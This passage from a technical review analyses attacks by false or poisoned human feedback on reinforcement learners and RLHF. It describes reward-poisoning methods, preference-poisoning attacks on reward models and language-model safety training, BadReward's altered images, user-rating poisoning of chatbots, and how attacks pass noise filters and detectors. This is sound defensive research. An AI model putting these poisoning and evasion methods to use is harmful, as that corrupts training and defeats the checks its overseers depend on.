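The robot could instead ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues use the term "decoupled feedback" for this arrangement, where the learner can find out about one state while it is in another. If at most q states give false readings, the learner can work out the shower's true reward from a reading taken in a state known to be safe, or from readings taken in more than 2q different states. With q = 1, readings from three different states are enough, because at least two must be true and true readings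 agree.

We can apply the same reasoning to trainers by asking several of them about the same move, but honest trainers also make mistakes. Suppose one trainer always lies and the others are independently right 80% of the time. With two honest trainers and one liar, the majority is right only when both honest trainers are, which happens 64% of the time and is worse than relying on one honest trainer alone. With four honest trainers and one liar, the majority is right 82% of the time, and with eight honest trainers and one liar, 94%. Everitt and colleagues consider their assumption natural for faulty sensors and suggest that human misjudgements probably need a different analysis.

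This check fails if the adversary has more accomplices than the owner allowed for, or if honest trainers share a misconception. An adversary can also choose states that few others comment on. If three trainers each comment on 20% of steps, as in Yamagata and colleagues' Pac-Man tests, and choose those steps independently, all three will comment on the same step less than 1% of the time. The owner would therefore have to request extra verdicts in the states that matter.

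A learner with no second source can reduce its losses without identifying which readings are false. Everitt and colleagues suggest that it choose at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of always going to the highest. With two false states out of 100, this lowers the upper limit on the average loss from 0.99 to about 0.26. However, the guarantee requires that good states be plentiful and that the learner be able to stay in any state, so it doesn't cover a robot that must respond correctly to one particular emergency.

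### Questions with known answers

An owner who already knows some of the right answers can use them to test the trainers and resolve the sign ambiguity. If the owner knows that calling for help is better than ignoring a fallen patient, the learner can reject any explanation of the feedback that ranks those two clips the other way round. Under the theorem's ideal conditions, one such comparison is enough to choose the correct sign for every reward and every trainer, even if most trainers are inverted. Hosseini and colleagues leave such external anchors to future work.

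Targeted trainers are harder to catch this way, because they can answer the test questions correctly and lie on the rest. Crowdsourcing companies have the same problem with gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in with the ordinary ones. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on crowdsourcing quality control*, built a browser plug-in and a server that help groups of workers share information and recognise these questions. The system exploits the limited number of gold questions.

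A small set of gold questions is a weakness because workers can compare the questions they saw. Suppose 100 workers each answer 100 questions, ten of which come from a pool of 20 gold questions, and three workers answer each ordinary question. Ten workers together will have seen each gold question five times on average, but each ordinary question only 0.3 times, so the questions that recur are probably tests. Varying the questions may not solve the problem, since Checco and colleagues report that their attack still works against various forms of randomisation and against program-generated gold questions.

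In experiments with data from a real crowdsourcing platform, workers with the plug-in spent more time on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work improved. These workers weren't trying to corrupt the results, though, and a saboteur could use the same information to decide when to be honest.

### Auditing the states that matter

If an owner checks feedback after the trainers have given it, adversaries have no check to recognise. The choice of which feedback to check then affects what the owner learns. For example, of the two trainers with C = 0.95 in the 100-state task, one errs at random while the other lies only in the five critical states.

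Suppose the owner checks verdicts from 100 randomly chosen visits. Each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong whichever trainer gave it, so the owner should expect five errors in either case. Checking more visits would measure the error rate more precisely but wouldn't help tell the trainers apart.

Instead, the owner could check one verdict in each of the five critical states. The targeted trainer will be wrong in all five. If the honest trainer's errors are independent, the probability of the same result is

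0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. Five well-chosen checks therefore distinguish two trainers whom any number of random checks would rate the same.

Even the random audit becomes informative if the owner records where the errors occur. Suppose it finds five errors. The targeted trainer's errors all fall in the same five states, so there is a 96% chance that at least two share a state. For the honest trainer, whose errors are spread over 100 states, the chance is about 10%. The owner can notice this without knowing which states are critical, but needs the right answer for every verdict checked.

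These calculations can rule out random error but can't establish malice. Suppose the owner believes that one trainer in 1,000 is a saboteur who lies in those five states and that nearly all the others make random errors. Five wrong answers out of five then make sabotage about 3,200 times as likely as random error. But if one trainer in 100 has an honest misconception that covers the same five states, a misconception is still ten times as likely as sabotage. The owner would be right to stop using the trainer's feedback in those states, but not to accuse the trainer of anything.

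An adversary can also lie in only one of the five critical states. This trainer will fail one check out of five, but an honest trainer with 95% accuracy has a 23% chance of failing at least one. The owner would have to check that state again on later visits. If errors are random, the honest trainer has a 1 in 8,000 chance of giving three wrong answers in a row there.

The audit also requires a list of critical states and the right answer for each. If the list has only five states, the owner could program the right moves instead of asking the trainers about them. Audits are more useful when there are too many critical states to check individually, because the owner can test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. If a trainer lies in every critical state, a sample of five is enough. If the trainer lies in only 1% of them, the owner must check 299 randomly chosen critical states to have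 a 95% chance of finding at least one lie. And if the adversary knows of a dangerous situation missing from the list, no sample will include it.

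## How little false feedback an attack needs, and whether detectors notice

The number of answers an owner must audit depends on how many an adversary has to falsify. Researchers use the term feedback poisoning for attacks that supply or alter feedback so that the learner acquires behaviour the attacker wants. Published attacks look small or large depending on what we compare the false answers with. A few thousand false answers may be a tiny fraction of the steps in a training run but a large fraction of the answers people gave.

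### Changing the score while the learner plays

Much of the theory for an attacker who changes the environment reward itself comes from two 2020 papers. This attacker is more powerful than a lying trainer, because the learner can no longer check anyone's feedback against that reward.

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the attacker can add to or subtract from each reward, up to a limit Δ per step. The attacker knows the task and the learning method, and can read the learner's table of estimated values at any time. The learner uses Q-learning, and the attacker wants it to take particular actions in a few target states.

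Success depends on Δ and on the gap in long-run value between the best action and the one the attacker wants. Q-learning multiplies rewards by a factor γ for each step they lie in the future, so a change of at most Δ in every reward can move a long-run value by at most Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is 10Δ. The attacker can lower the value of the best action and raise the value of the wanted one, which together can close a gap of 20Δ. With a single target state, the two thresholds are

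the attack must eventually fail if Δ < (1 − γ) × gap / 2

the attack can succeed if Δ > (1 + γ) × gap / 2

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five squares. Each move earns a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 1. The attacker wants a learner on the leftmost square to keep walking into the wall. The gap there is about 0.139, so the attack must fail if Δ is below 0.0069 and can succeed if Δ is above 0.132. The attack also succeeded in simulations with Δ at 0.1, so the upper threshold is higher than necessary.

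These thresholds help the learner most in critical states. Suppose escaping the ghost in Pac-Man is worth 500 points more than walking into it, and γ is 0.9. Then an attacker who can change each reward by less than 25 points cannot make the learner settle on walking into the ghost, although the learner may lose many games before it settles on escaping. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions.

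How fast an attack works depends on whether the attacker reacts to the learner. A non-adaptive attacker decides beforehand how much to change the reward for each action in each state, then has to wait for the learner to reach the relevant states on its own. An adaptive attacker watches the value table and changes rewards to lead the learner to the target state. On the row of five squares, a non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2 took about 9,430 steps to impose its target, and an adaptive attack with Δ = 1 took about 30.

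Part of that difference comes from the higher limit. But when both attackers had a limit of 2, the cost of the best non-adaptive attack grew exponentially with the length of the row, while the adaptive attack's cost grew in proportion to it. At a limit of 0.1, adapting brought no advantage.

The adaptive attack suits an adversary who targets only a few states. Each extra target state multiplies one term in the proven limit on the attack's effort by the number of actions divided by the exploration rate. That factor is 40 for a learner that has four actions and explores 10% of the time.

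### Forcing a policy on a learner of unknown design

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the attacker knows how the learner works. The attacker knows the task and wants the learner to follow one chosen policy in every state. The learner can use any method whose average regret shrinks to zero as training continues.

The attacker changes the rewards until the chosen policy beats every other policy by a small margin. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to compare the chosen policy with those that differ from it in a single state. With 100 states and four actions, that means 300 of the 4^100 possible policies. They also prove that suitable false rewards always exist if nothing limits the size of the changes. An attacker who can change only where each action leads may fail.

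The attacker then has to falsify fewer rewards if the learner is good at finding the best policy. Suppose the attacker leaves the rewards for the chosen policy's actions unchanged, as Rakhsha and colleagues do in one of their proofs. The attacker then falsifies a reward only when the learner departs from that policy, and a competent learner soon does so rarely. If the number of departures equals the square root of the number of steps, they make up 1% of the first 10,000 steps and 0.1% of the first million.

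### Comparisons that fit a different goal

In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a learner that has no environment reward. In online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the learner collects comparisons as it trains. The attacker intercepts the trainers' answers before they reach the learner and can replace any of them.

The learner in this study uses a method called Preference-to-Reward, which keeps one stretch of behaviour as a fixed reference. When the learner tries something new, trainers compare it with the reference many times, and the learner inverts the logistic formula to convert the share of answers favouring the new behaviour into a reward. If 65% of the answers favour the new behaviour, its reward is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 higher than the reference's. The learner stores the result and skips the comparisons when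 it can work out a behaviour's reward from earlier answers.

The attacker leaves the answers unchanged when the behaviour matches the target policy. Otherwise, the attacker replaces them with random answers, drawn with the probabilities that would apply if the behaviour had earned zero reward.

Yang and colleagues simulated this on an 11-by-11 grid with five possible moves. Moving right is best on every square, and the attacker wants the learner to move down. The reference is also a move down. The table applies the logistic formula to the rewards they used.

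| Move | True reward | Honest answers that prefer it to "down" | Answers after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 65% | 45% |
| Up | 0.7 | 62% | 45% |
| Stay | 0.5 | 57% | 45% |
| Left | 0.3 | 52% | 45% |
| Down | 0.2 | 50% | 50% |

Honest trainers would give the same answers as the altered ones if moving down were worth 0.2 and everything else were worth nothing, so a learner that looks for contradictions will find none. In the simulation, the learner switched from moving right to moving down across the grid.

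The attacker must know the true reward of the reference behaviour, and that behaviour must either fit the target policy or have a true reward of zero. Otherwise the false answers would not fit the logistic formula.

### Small compared with what

Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of answers the attacker has to change before the learner settles on the target policy. The limit grows with the complexity of the task and the precision the learner aims for. Once the learner has settled on the target policy, it mostly repeats behaviour the attacker wants, so the attacker doesn't have to change answers about that behaviour. In the simulation, the number of attacks therefore grew more slowly than the number of stretches of behaviour.

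The attack is large, however, as a share of the trainers' answers. The grid has 605 combinations of square and move, and in 484 of them the move is not "down". The learner stores its results, so it asks only one batch of questions about each combination. If it asks about all of them, the attacker has to interfere with four-fifths of the batches. Replacing an honest answer with an independent random one changes it about half the time in this grid, so roughly 40% of all the answers would be false. Someone who controls the channel between the trainers and the learner could do that, but one malicious trainer in a team of 20 could not.

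### A defence for a known budget

Yang and colleagues also propose a defence, Robust Preference-to-Reward. It assumes that the attacker can falsify at most B of the m answers about any one stretch of behaviour, and that the owner knows B. The learner corrects the share of answers that favour a behaviour as follows:

corrected share = share + B/(B + m) × (1 − share)

With 100 answers and a budget of 10, a share of 40% rises to 45.5% and one of 90% to 90.9%. Low shares rise the most, which encourages the learner to keep trying behaviour that false answers may have made look bad. But the correction never changes which of two behaviours has the higher share, so if false answers have put "down" ahead of "right", "down" stays ahead. The learner's main protection is therefore to ask enough questions that B false answers cannot reverse the order.

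The guarantee requires a great many questions. Yang and colleagues prove that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability if, among other conditions, m is at least

32 × B × √d / (α × ε₀)

where d measures the complexity of the task, α is the smallest slope of the logistic curve and ε₀ is the required precision. With their settings for the grid (d = 605, α = 0.196 and ε₀ = 0.0025), the learner needs about 1.6 million answers for every false one.

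Their simulation used the same proportion of false answers. Their formulas for B and m give about 5 million false answers out of 8 trillion for each combination of square and move. At four seconds per comparison, a person would need about a million years to answer the questions for one combination. The defended learner chose the best move 97.72% of the time under attack, the same rate as an undefended learner that was not attacked. False answers were so rare that almost any learner would have passed the test.

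The constants come from a worst-case proof, so the method may work with far fewer answers, but the simulation provides no evidence of this. The guarantee, like those of the corruption-robust methods, also offers little protection against a malicious trainer who supplies a fixed 5% of the answers, because the number of lies grows with the number of questions.

### Smaller shares in stored datasets

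Attackers have succeeded with a much smaller share of false answers when they could pick which answers to falsify in a dataset that people had already labelled. Unlike in interactive learning, the learner in this setting gets all its feedback at once, but these attacks give a better idea of how few false answers can be enough.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, study an attacker who reverses some of the comparisons used to fit a reward model so that the model rates certain outcomes higher or lower than it should. They tested attacks on simulated robots, Atari games, a recommendation dataset and safety training for a language model with 7 billion parameters. The best attacks often had success rates near 100% with 1% to 10% of the comparisons reversed, and in the safety training 0.3% was enough. Both the success rate and the most effective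 type of attack varied considerably between tasks.

One trainer in a team of 300 would supply about 0.3% of the comparisons, but could falsify only the ones they received. The attacker in the strongest version of this study knows the whole dataset and can falsify the most useful comparisons, whoever answered them. The 0.3% figure therefore probably understates how much false feedback a single trainer would need.

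Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculate a minimum instead. They study Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy from comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. For a simple class of policies, each reversed comparison pushes the training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. The attacker's pushes have to cancel the honest data's pull away from the target policy, so

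number of reversals ≥ G / (2β)

where G is the strength of that pull and β is a setting of the training method. With G = 100 and β = 0.1, the attacker must reverse at least 500 comparisons. Doubling the dataset with the same mix of answers would roughly double the pull, so the minimum share of false answers would stay about the same. A target policy close to the honest one usually has a smaller G, which again favours an attacker with a narrow aim.

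Zhou, Gao and Qi (2025), in *Data Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, designed two attacks that malicious annotators could carry out and tested them in three robot-control environments. They conclude that learning from human feedback is vulnerable in robot control too. Their learners also trained on stored data, so the attacks did not have to respond to a robot whose behaviour was changing.

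Chatbots that learn from user ratings are easier to attack, because anyone with an account can act as a trainer. Zhang and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users deliberately taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines whether users can insert false knowledge into a language model through their feedback. Its experiments start with a privileged attacker and remove privileges until the attacker can only send queries and rate the responses. With 200 poisoned examples in a training set of 2,000, the model came to accept imaginary entities as real. Other experiments tried to insert misinformation and insecure programming habits. One user of a popular service would find it hard to poison 10% of the training data, unless the operator trained on a small selection of the ratings.

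### False labels that pass a noise filter

An owner might hope to remove false answers before they do damage. RIME, one of the methods Hosseini and colleagues compared with their own, does this by checking each answer against the reward model's prediction. When an answer picks one clip, its disagreement score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the reward model gave to that choice. If the model rates clip A four points above clip B, an answer that prefers B scores 4.0. If A is only 0.2 points ahead, the same answer scores 0.8. RIME keeps answers with low scores and reverses some of those with high scores.

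*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested false labels built to pass this filter. A program that knew the right answers falsified the comparisons where the wrong answer would disagree least with the reward model. The table gives RIME's average return on three simulated walking and running tasks, with false labels placed at random and with false labels built to pass the filter.

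| Task | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false | 40% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 848 / 898 | 633 / 822 | 363 / 550 | 120 / 217 |
| HalfCheetah | 652 / 565 | 555 / 531 | 473 / 408 | 309 / 26 |
| Quadruped | 575 / 508 | 328 / 432 | 313 / 85 | 102 / 79 |

The purpose-built labels did more damage than random ones in HalfCheetah at every level and in Quadruped at every level but one, but they did less damage in Walker. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The differences are clearest for HalfCheetah at 40% and Quadruped at 30%.

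Li and colleagues conclude that the filter's ability to cope with noise depends on the task. One likely reason is that the filter limits which lies an attacker can get through. When the reward model is fairly good, the only false answers that pass are about clips of nearly equal value, and those do little harm. When the model is still poor, false answers about important differences may also pass and keep it from improving.

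A noise filter can also worsen performance. Li and colleagues compared RIME, which has such a filter, with three methods that don't, under eight kinds of structured noise. RIME was not the best method in 94% of the cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

### Pairs that honest trainers label correctly

An attacker can sometimes poison feedback without giving a false answer. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, an attack on models that generate images from written prompts. In its more realistic version, the attacker submits pairs of images, one good and one worse, for other people to compare. The attacker alters the good image very slightly, so that the software that converts images into numerical features for the reward model treats it as containing something else. Honest trainers still pick the good image, and the reward model learns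 from the altered features. For example, the trainers see a bowl of fruit, while the reward model learns to associate the word "fruit" with strawberries.

This version of the attack assumes that the attacker can submit images to the labelling process and has a copy of the image-reading software. Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of a preference dataset of about 45,000 comparisons. In one image generator trained by reinforcement learning with the corrupted reward model, the share of fruit prompts that produced strawberries rose from 6% to 90%.

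BadReward failed when the attacker wanted pictures of cats to look like flat anime drawings. The image generator had produced no such picture in 256 attempts before the attack, and it did so only 2% of the time afterwards. A false reward can reinforce only behaviour that the learner tries. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacker can lead the learner to the target state, but BadReward's attacker cannot, because it submits everything in advance.

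Duan and colleagues also checked whether people would notice the altered images. Three annotators judged each of 120 altered pairs. By majority vote, they preferred the altered image in 92% of the pairs and flagged only one pair as anomalous.

### What a 5% false-alarm rate means

Statistical detectors did somewhat better than people. Duan and colleagues tested six. Four flagged unusual image features, and two flagged preferred images that a clean reward model scored unexpectedly low. With each detector set to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean pairs, the better of the two reward-based detectors caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, and the best of the six caught 23.8%. The 23.8% figure may overstate how well that detector recognizes the attack, because different generators made the clean and poisoned images, and it may have detected that difference instead.

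Even a 5% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, because clean pairs vastly outnumber poisoned ones. If 100 of 10,000 pairs are poisoned, the 9,900 clean pairs produce 495 false alarms at that rate, or 99 at a stricter rate of 1%.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Poisoned pairs caught, out of 100 | All flagged pairs | Share of flagged pairs that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward-based detector | 5% | 9 | 504 | 1.7% |
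| Best image-feature detector | 5% | 24 | 519 | 4.6% |
| Best image-feature detector | 1% | 6 | 105 | 6.1% |

An owner who checked every pair flagged by the best reward-based detector would examine more than 50 clean pairs for each poisoned one. Even then, the owner might not be able to tell which pairs were poisoned, because annotators who looked directly at the altered images found almost nothing wrong with them.

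The owner could instead delete every flagged pair without looking at it. If 2% of the pairs are poisoned, as in the main experiments, deleting those flagged by the best detector would lower that share to about 1.6% and throw away 5% of the clean data. In a separate test, in which the attacker also controlled the labels, the reward model's bias was already at its strongest when 1.5% of the pairs were poisoned.

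Filtering the finished images helped only when the attacker's goal was itself offensive. Duan and colleagues tested two filters, one of which blocked 149 of 159 images that contained blood. For the other five goals, which included strawberries and bald chief executives, neither filter lowered the attack's success rate by more than three percentage points.

### False labels and dishonest trainers

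Detectors like these judge one pair at a time, but an owner who knows where each pair came from can also count the flagged pairs from each contributor. Suppose that 20 people each submit 500 pairs and that one of them submitted all 100 poisoned pairs. With the best detector at a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest contributor can expect 25 flagged pairs, give or take about five. The attacker can expect 44, which would stand out. With the best reward-based detector, the attacker can expect only 29, which is within the usual range for an honest contributor. If the poisoned pairs were spread evenly over 20 accounts, even the best detector would flag only about 26 pairs per account, too few to reveal the attack.

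In BadReward, a detector would need to watch whoever supplied the images, because the people who labelled them answered honestly. A low accuracy estimate for any of those labellers would be wrong. Duan and colleagues write that their images pass, "by construction", the per-person trust scores that labelling companies use, but they did not test this.

Most of the other attacks in this section also concern individual answers. Yang and colleagues' attacker alters answers from every trainer, so comparing trainers would not reveal the attack if it treated them all alike. Li and colleagues' program chooses labels without regard to who gave them. Wu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues consider malicious annotators, but Wu and colleagues' attacker can reverse a limited number of labels and has no personal record to protect.

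None of these studies attacked a reinforcement learner that estimates each trainer's accuracy. The nearest evidence comes from the crowdsourcing attacks, which got past such estimators but involved no reinforcement learning, and from Hosseini and colleagues' part-time adversaries, who lied at random moments. A direct test would be easy to set up because Yamagata and colleagues' simulation already has the five-by-five Pac-Man board, the estimator and eight trainers. The simulation would need only one more trainer, who lies when the ghost is one square away.

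## Whether honest trainers err at random

Any test for malice compares a trainer's record with the one an honest person would probably have produced. Repeated errors in the same few states are strong evidence of malice if honest people err at random, but if honest people tend to make the same mistakes in the same places, the test will wrongly flag many of them. Studies of real people have found that their errors are much more structured than the random ones in most simulations.

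### People who contradict the score

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked human choices against the environment reward in two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The choices contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other. An estimator like the one Yamagata and colleagues use, which ultimately judges trainers against the reward, would give these people a C of about 0.40 in the first dataset and 0.45 in the second. The Advise rule would then treat each of their choices as weak evidence for the opposite choice.

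Yang and colleagues describe the labels as exceptionally noisy, but random errors can push the error rate above one half only by chance. How likely that is depends on the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, pure guessing would produce 60 or more contradictions about 3% of the time, and 55 or more about 18% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, even a rate of 55% or more would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. In a large dataset, people would more likely have judged something other than the reward, such as how steady the hand looked.

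If they had, a method that uses an environment reward could classify them as inverted, while a method without one would classify them as reliable from the same answers. Hosseini and colleagues' learner, which has no environment reward, would adopt the standard that most of the trainers shared and assign those trainers positive trust.

The learner's results don't settle which is right. Yang and colleagues' method treated the labels as correct and scored 70 on the first dataset and 89 on the second, which suggests the labels were useful. But for these tasks it partly imitated the recorded behaviour, so it might have done well even with poor labels. Another method scored only 4.5 and 14.4 with labels from the same datasets. A better test would be to train the same learner once on the original labels and once on reversed ones.

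### Errors that lean one way

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used two collections of ratings on a 100-point scale, one of chatbot responses and one of how harmful various prompts were. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs of chatbot ratings and 36% of the pairs of harm ratings. One person rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

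The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Averaging over many raters would remove most random variation, but not a systematic difference like this one. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, and it persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

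Part of this pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. An owner who removed them to reduce noise would make the learner stricter without knowing whether that was an improvement.

Consistency checks also miss people who interpret the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can rate consistently, but if the system's owner has one meaning in mind, a rater who uses the other can look like an adversary with a specific target, because their errors all fall on one kind of answer.

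*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) looks for two other biases in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. Some labels seemed to favour an answer for its length or its flattery. Four annotators, two of them authors of the paper, rejudged the answers without seeing the original labels. The paper concludes that such biases are not uncommon in real data.

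### Praise and silence

People who train a learner as it acts also give patterned feedback. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), volunteers recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. They tended to praise a step if the dog had behaved badly before it, and to criticise the same step if the dog had behaved well.

These trainers were grading progress, which Advise can't represent. If a trainer praises a mediocre move ten times early in training and criticises it ten times later, the verdicts cancel out. The trainer's accuracy also appears to change halfway through, as it would if an adversary lied for part of the training.

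Cederborg and colleagues list other habits of human trainers from earlier studies. People use the feedback buttons to encourage the learner or comment on what it might do next. They praise more than they criticize, and stop praising once the learner seems to have mastered the task.

That last habit means silence can be a form of feedback. Cederborg and colleagues' 26 volunteers were silent about 30% of the time. On both Pac-Man boards, the learner did better when it counted silence as "right" than as "wrong", even with volunteers who had heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the recorded moves were better than random, and marking every move right worked better than marking every move wrong. The result may therefore be due more to the recordings than to what people mean by silence.

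Counting silence as approval also lets an adversary do harm without giving any false verdicts. At the C of 0.7 used in that study, each silence would multiply the odds that a move is good by 2.3, and three would multiply them by nearly 13. A trainer who said nothing whenever Pac-Man walked into the ghost would be counted as approving the move. An honest trainer who found those moments too fast to judge would produce the same record. The owner could avoid this by requiring an explicit verdict in critical states.

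### Trolls and helpers

Most of the evidence about real bad actors comes from public chatbots. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) first studied the problem with real messages and simulated users. Each user labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Half the users were helpers who always labelled correctly, and half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

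A classifier trained on all these labels had an error rate of 31%, compared with 8% when Ju and colleagues removed every troll example. To find the trolls without knowing who they were, the researchers trained classifiers on part of the data and compared the predictions with the labels in the rest. The table shows the results of removing different things.

| What the filter removed | Error with half the users trolls | Error with helpers only |
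|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 4% |
| Single labels that disagreed with the prediction | 19% | 5% |
| All labels from users who disagreed too often | 23% | 6% |
| Both | 12% | 5% |

Judging users alone was worse than judging single labels, because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. Combining the two methods improved results, but only 54% of the examples the combined filter removed were troll examples.

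It also failed against a more selective adversary. Ju and colleagues simulated "gaslight trolls", who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and mark them all safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter and 28% with the combined one, and no method got below 21%. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because nobody in the data labels such messages correctly. A learner has the same problem if a targeted trainer is the only person who comments on a critical state.

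Ju and colleagues then tested the idea on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had put online. Considering a user's other messages helped to identify poor ones. This supports the idea that people who misbehave once tend to do so again. But the test covered only what people typed, not any feedback they gave, so it doesn't show that these people give false feedback.

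In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. About 60,000 of nearly 228,000 conversations met that definition. Paid crowdworkers then judged a sample of the chatbot's messages, including ones that users had liked or complained about.

| User's reaction to the chatbot's message | Crowdworkers called it good, ordinary conversations | Crowdworkers called it good, adversarial conversations |
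|---|---|---|
| Liked it | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No reaction | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Called it inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Called it off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Called it nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |

Crowdworkers disputed complaints about as often in ordinary conversations as in adversarial ones. But likes were less informative in adversarial conversations, where 19% of liked messages were bad, compared with 23% of messages that got no reaction. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 8% and 15%. An owner who discarded all feedback from rude users would lose complaints about as accurate as anyone else's.

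The table also shows that a trainer can be wrong more often than right without being inverted. In ordinary conversations, crowdworkers disagreed with 54% of the complaints that a message was nonsensical. If C were estimated from those complaints alone, it would be below one half, and Advise would reverse them. But 46% of the messages that drew complaints were bad, compared with 15% of those that got no reaction, so the odds that a message was bad were nearly five times as high if someone complained about it. Advise assumes that a trainer is equally accurate about good and bad moves, but this assumption fails when bad moves are rare and people complain too readily.

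### Recovering from bad advice

A learner with an environment reward can sometimes recover from an adversary's advice without identifying the adversary. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) tested this in a version of the video game Mario Bros. in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*. Their method, object-focused advice, links each type of object to an action, such as jumping right at a chasm. The learner tries the advice a fixed number of times in each situation, for example 25, then ignores it and relies on what it has learned from the rewards.

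Five volunteers gave the best advice they could, and one of the researchers wrote adversarial advice. After 400 rounds of learning, Mario fell into chasms about 34% of the time with adversarial advice, the same as with no advice. The best volunteer's advice lowered the rate to about 16%. The adversarial advice therefore did no lasting damage, but the learner had to experience its consequences repeatedly in each situation.

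Mediocre advice was sometimes harder to recover from than adversarial advice. When a coin was up and to the right, adversarial advice soon earned negative rewards, so many other actions looked better, while mediocre advice earned a modest reward that fewer actions could beat. A saboteur might therefore do more lasting damage with mildly bad advice than with terrible advice.

The volunteers also made the same mistake as one another. Krening and colleagues asked them to say what Mario should do at each object by completing a fixed sentence aloud, and nearly every answer was "jump". Jumping straight up without moving forward eventually loses the level. When the same people chose from a list of actions with pictures of the objects, their answers varied again. Krening and colleagues attribute the poor answers to the effort of putting advice into the required form. A learner that judged trainers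 by how much they agreed with each other would have rated these volunteers highly, and anyone auditing the answers would have found several honest people making the same error across many objects.

### The missing comparison

No published study of interactive reinforcement learning appears to compare people told to sabotage the learner with people trying to help it. In the closest study, *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), Duan, Wang and colleagues told 25 people to make a simulated robot fail to hold an object. The participants pulled at the object instead of giving feedback, and they were not told that the robot was learning. Their pulling made the robot better at its task, because it learned to avoid weak grips. Its success rate with a bottle was between 64% and 74%, compared with 14% when it trained alone.

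Two other papers do not study human adversaries. The adversarial teacher in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) is a program, and the human teachers in its experiment were asked to be as helpful as possible. *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents* (2023) leaves malicious human feedback to future work.

Cederborg and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to compare honest trainers with adversarial ones, since all their volunteers judged the same recordings. Researchers could secretly ask half of a new group to use their feedback to get Pac-Man caught in one corner without arousing suspicion, then compare the two halves' judgments of each move.

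### The audit when mistakes come together

Until someone runs such a study, an owner has to assume how often honest people fail together, and the audit of five critical states is very sensitive to that assumption. Failing all five checks is about 3.2 million times as likely for a saboteur who always lies there as for an honest trainer with independent errors. If honest confusion makes all five answers wrong together 1% of the time, this likelihood ratio falls to

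1 / 0.01 = 100

The owner could not detect such confusion from the trainer's overall accuracy, because a trainer can be wrong 5% of the time in each critical state whether the errors are independent or always occur together. If they always occur together, the ratio is only 20.

Checking more states of the same kind wouldn't help much either. Each additional wrong answer would multiply the ratio by 20 if errors were independent, but a trainer who misunderstands how the ghost moves will probably get the sixth ghost state wrong for the same reason as the first five, so the ratio stays near 100. The owner should instead choose states so that no single misunderstanding would explain errors in all of them. If a second group of states involves a different danger, which honest people independently misunderstand 1% of the time, failing both groups raises the ratio to 10,000. If one trainer in 1,000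 is a saboteur, failing the second group as well as the first raises the probability of sabotage from about 9% to about 91%. This works only if the saboteur lies in both groups.

The 1% is only an illustration. To measure the true rate, the owner would have to audit many trainers already known to be honest. Even if the rate is 1%, there is a 77% chance of seeing no cases among 26 volunteers. The owner would need to see no cases among about 300 honest trainers to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The answers from Krening and colleagues' volunteers suggest that the rate also depends on how the owner asks the question, so the owner would have to measure it again for a new question format.
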